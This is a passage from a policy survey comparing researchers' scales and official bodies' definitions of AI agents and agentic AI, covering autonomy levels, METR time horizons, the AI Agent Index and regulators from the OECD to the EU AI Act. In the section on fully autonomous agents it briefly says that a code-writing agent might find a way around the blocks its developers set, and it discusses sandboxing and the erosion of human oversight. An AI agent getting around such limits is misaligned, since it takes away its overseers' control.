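The help an agent needs, the difficulty of its goal and the damage it could do can vary independently, so in 2025 several groups of researchers gave each property its own scale. A system then has several scores instead of one rank, which avoids the ranking problem of earlier graded definitions. The second AI Agent Index, which covers 2025, turned some of these scales into checkable cut-offs to choose its sample of agents.

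### Four dimensions and a profile

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compared seven definitions from computer science, including those of Russell and Norvig, Franklin and Graesser, and OpenAI. They settled on four properties, though they concede that not every definition mentions the last one:

- Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control.
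- Efficacy is the ability to perceive an environment and have a causal effect on it.
- Goal complexity is how complicated the goals are that a system can form or pursue.
- Generality is how wide a range of roles and tasks a system can handle.

Each has levels from 0 to 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted the autonomy levels from the car industry's scale for self-driving vehicles. The "principal" is whoever directs the system, usually a person:

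| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Automates one task, with direct oversight of the rest | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Automates a range of tasks while the principal stays ready to take over | One goal that needs a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
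| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions | A goal broken into subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human cognitive work |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Goals it generates itself, and underspecified objectives | All human cognitive work |

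Efficacy combines two judgments, one about how much a system can change in its environment and one about how much that environment matters:

| Environment | Can only observe it | Limited power to change it | Intermediate power | Comprehensive power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

In a mediated environment, the system affects the outside world only through people who interpret its output or act on it.

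The framework accounts for tool access and permissions under efficacy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can carry out trades worth millions of dollars. Both could run on the same model, but only the second needs permission to trade. None of OpenAI's four components covered permissions in this way.

The matrix has no obvious place for software that acts online, however. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the physical environment as tangible objects in a material space. When the shop's refund program pays customers without approval, no person mediates, but a bank transfer isn't a tangible object. Most products that companies sell as agents act on online systems like the shop's. The autonomy and efficacy scales also overlap. Removing the employee's approval raises the program's autonomy, and also its efficacy, because the program no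 longer acts through a person. A program that can only read gets E.0 everywhere, even if it reads thousands of private messages.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four scores into an "agentic profile". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, with tools attached, the profile is A.3, E.3, GC.4 and G.3:

- Its autonomy is intermediate because it can carry out long sequences of actions without direct supervision.
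- Its efficacy is E.3 because it acts mainly through people but can also operate a computer and call other software.
- Its goal complexity is high because it can coordinate several objectives over many steps.
- Its generality is G.3 because it works across language, computer use and analysis.

ChatGPT-3.5 without tools scores the same as Claude on generality and one level lower on the other three scales. A Waymo driverless car scores A.4, E.4, GC.4 and G.2, so it has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality. These profiles don't rank the two systems overall, and a regulator may not need an overall ranking. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using autonomy to decide how closely to monitor a system, efficacy to set safety requirements, goal complexity to choose methods of checking its work, and generality to decide whether one sector's rules are enough.

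The scores still depend on judgment. AlphaGo gets A.3 because people start and end its games and handle technical problems, but it chooses every move alone, which could justify A.4. Profiles also go out of date when a developer adds a tool or changes the setting. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, but leave open when a modified agent becomes a different one.

### Autonomy as the user's role

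Feng and colleagues, who define autonomy by how far developers design an agent to work without its user, divide it into five levels according to what the user does. They illustrate all five with one agent that has the same model, the same tools and the same request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022:

| Level | User's role | What the user does in the example |
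|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and runs the research, asking the agent for summaries or code when needed |
| L2 | Collaborator | Edits a shared plan, keeps some of the tasks and can take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | Comments on the agent's plan and gives preferences, but can't take over |
| L4 | Approver | Supplies passwords and confirms the report's format, while the agent decides the rest |
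| L5 | Observer | Reads a log of the agent's activity and can only switch it off |

The agent's abilities are the same in every row, which supports their claim that autonomy is a design decision. They also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand broadly as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but a lot of autonomy if it runs in the background all day with nobody checking. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. A rule could therefore restrict an agent's tools, its freedom to use them unchecked, or both.

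*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's own agents by risk, adopts all five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. Adding a tool that can alter a database would invalidate the certificate. Certificates would suit the refund program well, because the shop would have to apply again before it dropped the employee's approval.

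The test that Feng and colleagues suggest for assigning levels fits their definition less well. It measures how much help an agent needs, which depends on the agent's capability, and their scale is meant to exclude capability. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a user gives approvals, then advice, then more active help, until the agent reaches that rate. The least help that works determines the level. Suppose an agent completes 70% of tasks alone, 85% with approvals and 95% with advice. It is rated L4 if the required rate is 80% and L3 if it is 90%, although its design is the same. An agent that always asks permission but could succeed without it would be rated L5.

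A lawmaker would also have to notice that a "user" can be another AI agent, so an L2 agent might collaborate with its user at every step without any person being involved.

### Control over the program

The levels that Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face use in their 2025 paper rise as the model takes over decisions that a programmer would otherwise make:

| Level | What the model controls |
|---|---|
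| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs; the program just displays its output |
| Router | Which of the available paths the program takes |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs |
| Multi-step agent | Whether the program continues, and what it does next |
| Fully autonomous agent | The code itself, which the model writes and runs |

This scale is close to Anthropic's distinction but has more steps. Like that distinction, it leaves out whether a user must approve the system's actions. A coding assistant that writes a script and waits for its user's permission to run it ranks at or near the top of this scale because it can create new code, but it is at most an L4 agent on the scale of Feng and colleagues. The unattended calculator ranks lower on this scale because it needs only tool calls, but it may run at L5.

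Mitchell and colleagues give two versions of the top level. Their table requires only that the model create and execute new code, which Claude Code does every day. Their text describes systems that write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", which is much narrower and makes the level depend on what the developer has forbidden and whether the prohibition works.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

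Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody should develop agents at the top level. They start from the claim that people give up control as the level rises. This is true of developers by definition, since the levels measure how much of the program they have left to the model. It isn't necessarily true of users, who can keep a veto even over an agent that writes its own code.

Mitchell and colleagues then argue that risk grows as people give up control. They collected statements about agents from industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and considered how more autonomy would affect 14 values. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security increase, while assistiveness, efficiency and relevance could improve or suffer. These conclusions are reasoned forecasts, not measurements of harm. They also mix autonomy with access. The paper warns that an agent connected to a bank account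 could drain it, but so could a system at the tool-call level with permission to make payments. Autonomy increases the risk when access stays the same, which is a weaker claim than theirs but still useful.

At the four lower levels, developers decide which code an agent can reach and can block dangerous functions in advance. A top-level agent can write its own code, so it might find a way around the block. Developers can run that code in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what it can affect. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), sandboxing makes agents much easier to oversee but isn't always possible for a system that has to act directly in the world. The argument for singling out the top level is therefore strongest for agents that can write code freely and have broad access.

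Mitchell and colleagues find no clear benefit in full autonomy. If full autonomy only means writing and running code, this is hard to accept, because they also expect agents to become more useful as their level of autonomy rises. Feng and colleagues point out that users may introduce errors when the material is too complex for a person to follow. But an agent can be more useful and avoid these errors while a person is still able to stop it. If full autonomy means that nobody can stop the agent, Mitchell and colleagues have the stronger argument, and they apply the same condition to artificial general intelligence.

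They prefer semi-autonomous agents because people can step in. They recall that in 1980 computers wrongly indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the mistake by comparing several warning systems. Mitchell has since complicated this premise. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing agents wears down the abilities that oversight requires. Users who face repeated approval requests stop reading them closely, and people who rarely do a task themselves lose the skill to spot errors in it. The authors want developers to build in pauses that make people think, and employers to rotate overseers and keep their skills up through practice.

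*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible for humans to approve each action in long, complex chains. It recommends approval at defined points, depending on how risky and reversible an action is, with fewer checks once an agent has proved reliable. Although this doesn't make uncontrollable agents more attractive, it does mean that a system isn't safe merely because it is semi-autonomous, and that a rule requiring a person in the loop could lead people to approve many actions without reading the requests.

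Mitchell and colleagues make a good case for limits that an agent can't remove, but a much weaker one for banning agents that write code. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses "fully autonomous" differently, reserving it for AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. A coding agent that pursues only the goals people give it would fall outside that paper's ban, whatever code it writes. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also oppose full autonomy, but make an exception for a system that has limited capabilities, is reliably aligned with human aims, and has wholly contained effects.

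### Minimum conditions plus a spectrum

All of these scales describe agents without settling what counts as one. Mitchell and colleagues even place a program that only displays a model's answer on their agent scale. Bent thought the word needed a lower limit, and set three conditions:

- The system's actions must change its environment in a lasting way that others can observe or measure.
- It must pursue a goal by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt to its environment along the way.
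- It must keep a representation of its environment that influences its decisions and persists between interactions.

Simple chatbots and basic classifiers fail. A system that passes is rated threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of five dimensions: environmental interaction, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence, learning and adaptation, and autonomy.

In Bent's example, a robot vacuum cleaner rates as "threshold" for environmental interaction, because it has only basic sensors, and for goal-directed behaviour, because cleaning is its only objective. It rates as "intermediate" for temporal coherence, because it stores a map and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it can deal with simple problems and return to its charger. Learning is its weakest dimension, because it can't improve with experience.

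Bent is also inconsistent in excluding static expert systems (programs that apply a fixed set of rules) partly because they don't learn. Learning isn't one of the three conditions, and the vacuum cleaner doesn't learn either. The exclusion may still be right, because an expert system that didn't change its environment would fail the conditions anyway.

Language models with tools are harder to classify. Bent says they "may cross the threshold" if their tools have a genuine effect, they maintain a clear state and their behaviour goes beyond pattern matching. The condition on lasting memory could exclude an agent that spends an hour repairing a program and then forgets everything, although most developers would call it an agent. Bent acknowledges that two systems with similar architecture may fall on different sides of the threshold because of details in how they were built and deployed. That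 is reasonable for research, but two assessors could easily disagree about words such as "genuine" and "meaningfully".

Lassiter and Bent have since tried to attach tests to the dimensions. Their Agent Compendium, a public online resource from 2026, divides each dimension into components and lists existing metrics and benchmarks for them. For navigation, one measure gives an agent 0 for a run in which it misses its goal, and otherwise divides the shortest possible route by the length of the route it took. A robot that succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary scores 0.5. For tool use, the compendium's sources include a "Tool Dexterity Index":

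index = sum of tool-use scores ÷ total opportunities to use tools

Each best use of a tool scores 1, each misuse −1, and each failure to use a better tool −0.5. The total is divided by the number of opportunities, so an agent with seven best uses, two misuses and one failure to use a better tool in ten opportunities scores (7 − 2 − 0.5) ÷ 10 = 0.45.

Such measures make it easier to compare agents than the labels "intermediate" and "advanced" do, but they reflect skill in using tools, not what the tools can affect. An agent that manages a calendar perfectly and one that manages a company's bank accounts perfectly both score 1. Neither formula sets the point at which a system becomes an agent.

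### How long a task an agent can complete

Researchers have put more effort into measuring long horizons than any other property. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite the method as one way to approximate goal complexity.

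METR explains the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success to the human time. The curve has this form, where *t* is the human time, *h* is the horizon and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

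chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*)

An agent with a two-hour horizon and *b* = 1 has a 50% chance of completing a two-hour task, an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour task.

METR stresses that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people. The figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. The task must also be a single coherent piece of work, so solving a thousand one-hour problems doesn't count as a thousand-hour task. The horizon is also independent of how much an agent is permitted to do, so a company can use a model with a very long horizon at L1, with a person directing every step.

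Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of the leading models of early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too short to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. On 20 November 2026 it published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) gives the new figures in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information: recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

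The trend in METR's time horizons is more secure than the exact figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

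A model's measured time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. A rule that applied above a horizon of, say, eight hours would therefore have to specify the tasks, the success rate and the version of the test. It would also cover a capable model that was not connected to any tools or other systems.

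### The 2025 AI Agent Index

Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, needed conditions they could apply to real products. They chose not to write a new definition. Instead they drew on Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues, and set a minimum for each of four properties. To enter the index, a system also had to pass tests of impact and practicality:

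| Condition | Cut-off | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | At least intermediate | Principled, though the exact level is a judgment |
| Goal complexity | At least three autonomous tool calls, from a high-level request | Principled in aim, practical in the number |
| Environmental interaction | Write access to a computer, and a choice of tools | Principled |
| Generality | Handles underspecified instructions and adapts to new tasks | Partly principled |
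| Impact (any one) | Enough public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer on certain industry lists | Practical |
| Availability | Open to the public and usable without software expertise | Practical |
| General purpose | Not limited to one field, such as coding or law | Practical |

Searches with the help of language models produced 95 candidates, and 30 systems met the conditions at the end of 2025. Twelve are chat applications with extensive tools, five mainly operate a browser or computer, and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks. The first index had 67 systems. Staufer and colleagues wanted to study fewer products in more depth, so the drop does not reflect a change in how many agents exist.

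Write access is the best-justified cut-off. A system that can change files or accounts can do damage without waiting for a person to act on its advice, which Chan and colleagues call directness of impact. Write access is also fairly easy to check. But access to a scratch folder counts the same as access to a payroll database, so the cut-off shows that a system can act without showing how much damage it could do.

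The number three has no such basis. Two calls are enough for the result of one action to influence the next, and a model can make three calls without planning, for example by looking up the weather in three cities. A coding agent could also put a long series of actions into one script and run it with a single call. The threshold works in the index because developers had no reason to design around it. If a legal duty began at the third call, they could combine several small tools into one to stay below the threshold.

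The autonomy condition is inexact because it equates two levels that don't seem to match. Staufer and colleagues take the wording of A.3 from Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, under which a system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. They equate it with L2, where the user is a collaborator who shares the work and can take over at any time. L2 seems closer to A.2, while A.3 looks more like L3, where the agent leads and consults the user. A product between these levels could therefore qualify on one scale and fail on the other.

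The index differs from the ordinary idea of an agent mainly in requiring breadth. Staufer and colleagues say they excluded specialised products to concentrate on those with the broadest impact. The index includes Claude Code because it can do general tasks by writing code, but excludes GitHub Copilot as a coding-only tool. It would also exclude a Waymo car, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles rate the car higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on autonomy and efficacy.

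The impact and availability conditions are unrelated to agency. A company's internal agent could meet all four agency conditions and still be left out of the index because the public can't use it. The 13 business platforms are typically workflow builders in which an agent handles some of the steps, so many of the systems customers build with them might count as workflows under Anthropic's 2024 guide. Staufer and colleagues rated each platform by the most capable agent a customer could readily set up. They relied on public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with developers and ran no experiments, so they judged even the three tool calls from descriptions instead of counting them.

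## How official bodies define agents and agentic AI

The OECD, the most systematic of the official bodies, began by collecting other people's definitions. This work led to *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper by Luis Aranda and Kasumi Sugimoto. Delegates to the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum, discussed a draft in November 2025, and the OECD published the paper in February 2026.

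### What 18 definitions have in common

Aranda and Sugimoto started from the OECD's definition of an AI system, which closely resembles the one in the EU AI Act. Under that definition, a machine-based system has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings. Systems also vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are. This gives seven elements, and the two authors checked which of them appear in existing definitions of AI agents. The marketing news site PPC Land reports the results:

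| Element | How often definitions of AI agents include it |
|---|---|
| Objectives | 18 of 18 |
| Outputs, typically actions | 18 of 18 |
| Autonomy | In most |
| Influence on the environment | Frequently |
| Adaptiveness | Frequently |
| Inference | Frequently, but often only by implication |
| Data and input | 4 of 18 |

Darous puts the number of definitions in the paper at around ten, but these counts are out of 18 sources.

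All 18 sources include an objective and an output, but these two elements do little to separate agents from other AI. A spam filter has both, as does every AI system under the OECD's definition. An agent differs in that its output is typically an action. The low count for input is surprising, since Russell and Norvig's textbook definition begins with sensors. PPC Land attributes it to writers taking an agent's handling of data for granted.

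This method can count only properties of AI systems in general, so it has no row for tool access, long horizons or the number of agents. The OECD's definitions include all three, and the counts don't support those parts of them. The OECD defines an AI agent as having "a degree of autonomy", sensing and affecting its surroundings, and using tools where necessary to reach particular goals and adapt to change. Agentic AI, in its definition, "generally refers" to several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue complex objectives over extended periods with minimal supervision.

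The paper's figures on uptake use still other definitions. About half of the developers who answered a survey by the website Stack Overflow used AI agents or planned to, but the survey described agents as operating with "minimal to no direct human intervention", which is stricter than the OECD's "degree of autonomy". The paper also says that the number of projects using agentic AI frameworks on the code-sharing site GitHub rose 920% between early 2023 and mid-2025. These frameworks include AutoGPT, which can run a single agent, so the figure doesn't measure agentic AI in the OECD's narrower sense. In September 2026 the OECD published a follow-up paper based on interviews with practitioners, according to *Agentic AI Project*, a page from NICT, the Japanese research institute involved in the work.

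### Levels of action and the meaning of agency

The OECD paper describes four levels of "action autonomy":

- No-action autonomy: the system can make recommendations, but only a person decides whether to act.
- Low-action autonomy: the system suggests an action and takes it only if a person approves.
- Medium-action autonomy: the system acts unless a person steps in to stop it.
- High-action autonomy: the system acts with no human involvement.

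These levels fit single actions better than whole systems. In January, the shop's refund program was at the low level because an employee approved every refund. From March, refunds of €50 or more stayed at the low level, while smaller ones moved to medium if an employee was watching and could stop a payment, and to high otherwise. Classifying each action separately makes the scale useful for drafting rules that require approval for some actions and not for others. The scale also extends further than that of Feng and colleagues, whose top level still lets the user switch the agent off. The OECD would class that as medium.

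The OECD separates autonomy from agency. It defines autonomy, as most policy writing does, as the capacity to act without direct human involvement. To have agency, a system must also be able to formulate goals independently, reason over the long term and adapt its strategy. A thermostat or a basic self-driving vehicle has autonomy without agency.

Chan and colleagues also separate the two words, but their standard for agency is much lower, since a system can gain agency by working out how to reach somebody else's goal. Shavit and colleagues leave self-motivation out of agenticness. The OECD's concept of agency is closer to autonomy in the strict ISO/IEC sense, under which a system can change its own goal. Because the OECD's definition of an AI agent doesn't require a system to form its own goals, a system can meet that definition and have almost no agency as the OECD uses the word.

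### One capable system or several coordinated agents?

The OECD prefers the plural because it sees agentic AI as partly social. According to its summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, the value of these systems comes from interacting with other agents, people and institutions as well as from acting autonomously.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had made the same distinction in November 2025. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) describes AI agents as "single systems" that can perform certain tasks autonomously, while agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". The European Commission also mentions this usage, but says only that the term "sometimes" has this meaning.

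Under other official definitions, a single agent can qualify as agentic AI. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a guide published in February 2026 by Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, includes "one or more agents" among the components of an agentic system. Darous nevertheless groups the AEPD with the bodies that equate agentic AI with a multi-agent system, perhaps because the quoted phrase comes from a passage on multi-agent architecture. But the guide's introduction treats agentic AI and AI agents as the same thing, and its main example is an agent that arranges an employee's business trip by itself.

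The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) sets no minimum number of agents either. It says that integrating language models or other foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses) with tools creates "what the industry calls 'agentic AI'". Wired-Gov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* lists some of the tasks the ICO has in mind, such as booking travel or writing and testing code, all of which one agent could do.

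CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, uses one definition for both terms. Its *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026) defines an AI agent as a computer program that can make decisions or carry out actions, and coordinate them, using AI models. The council prefers "agentic AI" because it thinks "AI agents" suggests a choice between automation and human control, when people can still approve individual steps. In a guide from the Gouvernement du Québec, agentic AI is instead a category of system that can pursue an objective, arrange the steps and consult sources or use tools within set limits, and an AI agent is one concrete instance of it.

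Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, released at Davos on 22 January 2026, defines agentic AI as systems that can "plan across multiple steps to achieve specified objectives ...". *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes this passage along with the framework's statement that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". The definition leaves unclear whether a system with only one agent qualifies. Read strictly, the plural "agents" would exclude it, but "using AI agents" more plausibly describes the technology than sets a minimum number. The definition doesn't mention coordination, and a single agent could have all the features that the framework attributes to agents: independent planning and action over several steps toward a user's goal.

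Delegations from the United Kingdom and Singapore contributed to the OECD paper, but contributing didn't commit a country to using the OECD's vocabulary in its other official texts. Some writers who repeat the OECD's wording also describe agentic AI more loosely. For example, Inria (2026), a publication of the French computer-science institute, reproduces both OECD definitions, but its own list of characteristics includes agentic systems with a person in the loop, which fits poorly with the OECD's "minimal human supervision".

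There is a good argument for a separate term for groups of agents, since CIANum lists problems that arise only when agents interact. Two agents may understand the same instruction differently and make contradictory decisions, and unexpected behaviour becomes more likely as agents grow in number and variety. However, researchers were already calling such a group a "multi-agent system" long before language models. The OECD and the EDPS use "agentic" for the same thing, which leaves the word unavailable for a capable system that works alone.

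### A powerful agent working alone

Suppose a company gives one coding agent permission to change the software that manages its customers' accounts. The agent consists of a single language model in an agent loop, and it works through the night with nobody approving its steps. Whether the agent is "agentic" depends on whose definition applies:

| Source | Is the lone agent "agentic"? | Deciding condition |
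|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes, to a high degree if it succeeds | It reaches a complex goal with limited supervision |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Its model directs its own process and use of tools |
| ICO | Yes | It combines a language model with tools |
| AEPD | Yes | One agent is enough |
| CIANum | Yes | "AI agent" and "agentic AI" share a definition |
| Gouvernement du Québec | Yes | Every AI agent is an instance of agentic AI |
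| Singapore | Probably | It plans and acts over several steps |
| OECD | No, it is an AI agent | Agentic AI generally has several coordinated agents |
| EDPS | No, it is an AI agent | Agentic AI coordinates several agents |

If the coding agent starts a second agent to run its tests, the pair becomes agentic AI under the EDPS's wording, even though the coding agent has the same permissions as before and still nobody supervises it. An agent that decides whether to start helpers could move in and out of the category from one job to the next.

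The OECD's definition is also hard to apply because it combines the number of agents with other conditions. OpenAI's triage agent and the specialist that takes over from it are a system of coordinated agents, but they may finish in seconds and handle only routine questions. The lone coding agent works for hours on a more open-ended task, so it meets the OECD's conditions on time and supervision but not the one on number. The phrase "generally refers" allows exceptions, so neither case has a clear answer.

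The OECD and the EDPS also define AI agents, so neither treats a lone agent as unimportant. Problems are more likely when someone combines a recommendation from one document with a definition from another. An insurer might follow OpenAI's advice and require a record of every action by an "agentic" system, but use the EDPS's definition because it comes from a public authority. The insurer would then require records from a pair of simple customer-service agents but not from a lone coding agent.

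### Must an agent contain a language model?

The AEPD's guide defines an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". These include small models and multimodal ones, which also handle material such as images. This wording alone would cover a translation app, but the guide narrows it by explaining that agents characteristically use the model to reason, break a task into subtasks and direct the action.

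The AEPD then lists characteristics that agents have "to a greater or lesser degree", including autonomy, perception, proactivity, planning and memory. Its definition therefore requires a language model but treats these other characteristics as matters of degree. The guide includes prompt chaining and deterministic workflow engines among the techniques an agent may use, so some of what Anthropic calls workflows could count as agents under the Spanish definition. The AEPD also explains that an agent "learns" by adjusting its behaviour through memory and feedback, which doesn't require retraining the model.

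The ICO defines an agent as any software or system that performs tasks or processes, at "varying levels of sophistication". This definition doesn't require a language model and is broad enough to include the payroll program that Franklin and Graesser wanted to exclude. The ICO's definition of "agentic AI" is much narrower. It requires a language model or other foundation model connected to tools, and, according to Slaughter and May's *ICO publishes report on agentic AI and its data privacy implications*, a law firm's summary, the system is also likely to be able to plan, reason, take actions and learn. The OECD also treats agentic AI as narrower than agents, but it bases the distinction on the number of agents, while the ICO bases it on what the system contains.

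CIANum requires an AI model but not a language model. A footnote to its definition mentions models for vision and reasoning as alternatives. However, its scale of autonomy covers more than its definition does:

| Level | Kind of system | CIANum's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simple automation that follows fixed rules | Software that enters invoice data, or a car's cruise control |
| 2 | Intelligent automation that extracts or analyses data | Text recognition for receipts, or emergency braking that uses computer vision |
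| 3 | Agentic workflows that alternate automated steps with human approval | Several agents that check a bank customer's identity and prepare a credit decision |
| 4 | Semi-autonomous agents whose decisions need human approval | A system that predicts hospital admissions and proposes staffing |
| 5 | Fully autonomous agents that learn continuously and set their own goals | A business that finds market opportunities, builds prototypes and hires people |

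Cruise control can hold a steady speed without an AI model, so the first level of CIANum's scale includes systems that don't meet the definition. The invoice software is robotic process automation, so a vendor accused of agent washing could cite the scale in its defence.

The scale also measures something different from the OECD's levels, giving more weight to how sophisticated and proactive a system is. A system on CIANum's fourth level still needs a person to approve its decisions, which puts it on the OECD's second-lowest level. CIANum regards the fifth level as out of reach for now because it requires continual learning and the ability to choose goals.

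Other official texts don't state that an agent must use a language model, but they seem to imply it. Darous notes that the EDPS's definitions never mention language models, although all its examples rely on foundation models.

The dispute affects how to classify the software that DeepMind and Google trained to control cooling in data centres. The software takes in readings, acts on the physical world and pursues a goal, but it doesn't use a language model. It is an agent under CIANum's definition and very probably under the OECD's, but not under the AEPD's. It is an agent but not agentic AI under the ICO's definitions, unless it uses another kind of foundation model.

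If a definition requires an agent to contain a language model, an inspector can usually find out whether a product meets that requirement, which is easier than judging whether it has enough autonomy. The requirement also directs attention to weaknesses that these models introduce, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. However, it would exclude equally capable agents built on another kind of model, even though they would pose many of the same risks.

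Data-protection authorities can tolerate this disagreement because their law applies to the use of personal data, whether or not the software counts as "agentic". The AEPD advises organisations to imagine first that an office assistant or a travel agency is doing the agent's work. The questions about purpose, legal basis and how much data is necessary are the same, and the organisation can then consider what the agent adds. The ICO likewise emphasises which data and tools a system can access and what controls apply to it.

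### Which definitions bind anyone?

None of the definitions above creates a legal duty by itself. The OECD's definition appears in a working paper, CIANum's in a first explanatory note, and the ICO's in a report that Slaughter and May describe as "not formal guidance". Singapore's framework is voluntary. The AEPD's guide explains how existing data-protection law applies to agents. That law is binding, but the guide's definition doesn't determine who must obey it.

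China addressed the subject in its *Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents* (2026). In Chinese government, "opinions" are normally policy documents that set tasks for ministries and local authorities. They don't have the force of a statute, but officials generally have to act on them, so companies may feel their effects sooner than those of a voluntary framework.

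In a working paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer compares the Chinese opinions with instruments from several other governments and international bodies. Backer describes their common subject as "systems capable of sustained, multi-step, tool-using autonomous action", which would include a lone agent and doesn't require a language model. This description is Backer's own, not China's, and is broad enough to cover instruments as general as the EU AI Act. Backer also warns that the instruments differ greatly in purpose despite sharing words such as "autonomy" and "oversight". On this reading, Singapore's framework is mainly about market integrity, and China's is mainly about modernisation coordinated by the party and the state. Two governments might therefore apply identical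 definitions quite differently.

Surveys of the field have found no US statute that defines an AI agent in the current sense. As of March 2026, Osmond and Jego knew of no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations anywhere. The American text in their survey is a risk-management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which doesn't define the term. Raji and Bashir also found no US governance framework specific to agentic AI, and the American texts in Backer's comparison are all executive orders or presidential memoranda. These surveys didn't cover bills pending in Congress and the state legislatures, some of which may contain a definition. California has passed a law on AI defences, but it applies to AI in general and doesn't define agents.

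The E-SIGN Act of 2000, a federal statute that gives electronic contracts legal force, defines a software agent, though not an AI agent specifically. Under the Act, an "electronic agent" is a program or other automated means used independently to start an action or respond to electronic records without a person's review at the time. An online shop's order-confirmation program meets this definition, as does a refund program when it pays a customer without approval. Neither needs a language model or a second agent to qualify. The definition can be this broad because the rule attached to it is limited. A court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

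## EU law: no definition of an agent, but autonomy and tools count

Unlike the E-SIGN Act, the EU AI Act doesn't define an agent of any kind, though it imposes much heavier duties. It applies to AI systems and to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which developers build into other products. An agent usually involves both. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) regard the omission as deliberate. They say lawmakers defined an AI system by what it does so that they wouldn't have to revise the law whenever developers found a new way to build one.

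### Article 3(1), element by element

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide this definition into seven elements. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means.

| Element | The Commission's reading | An agent built on a language model |
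|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Meets it |
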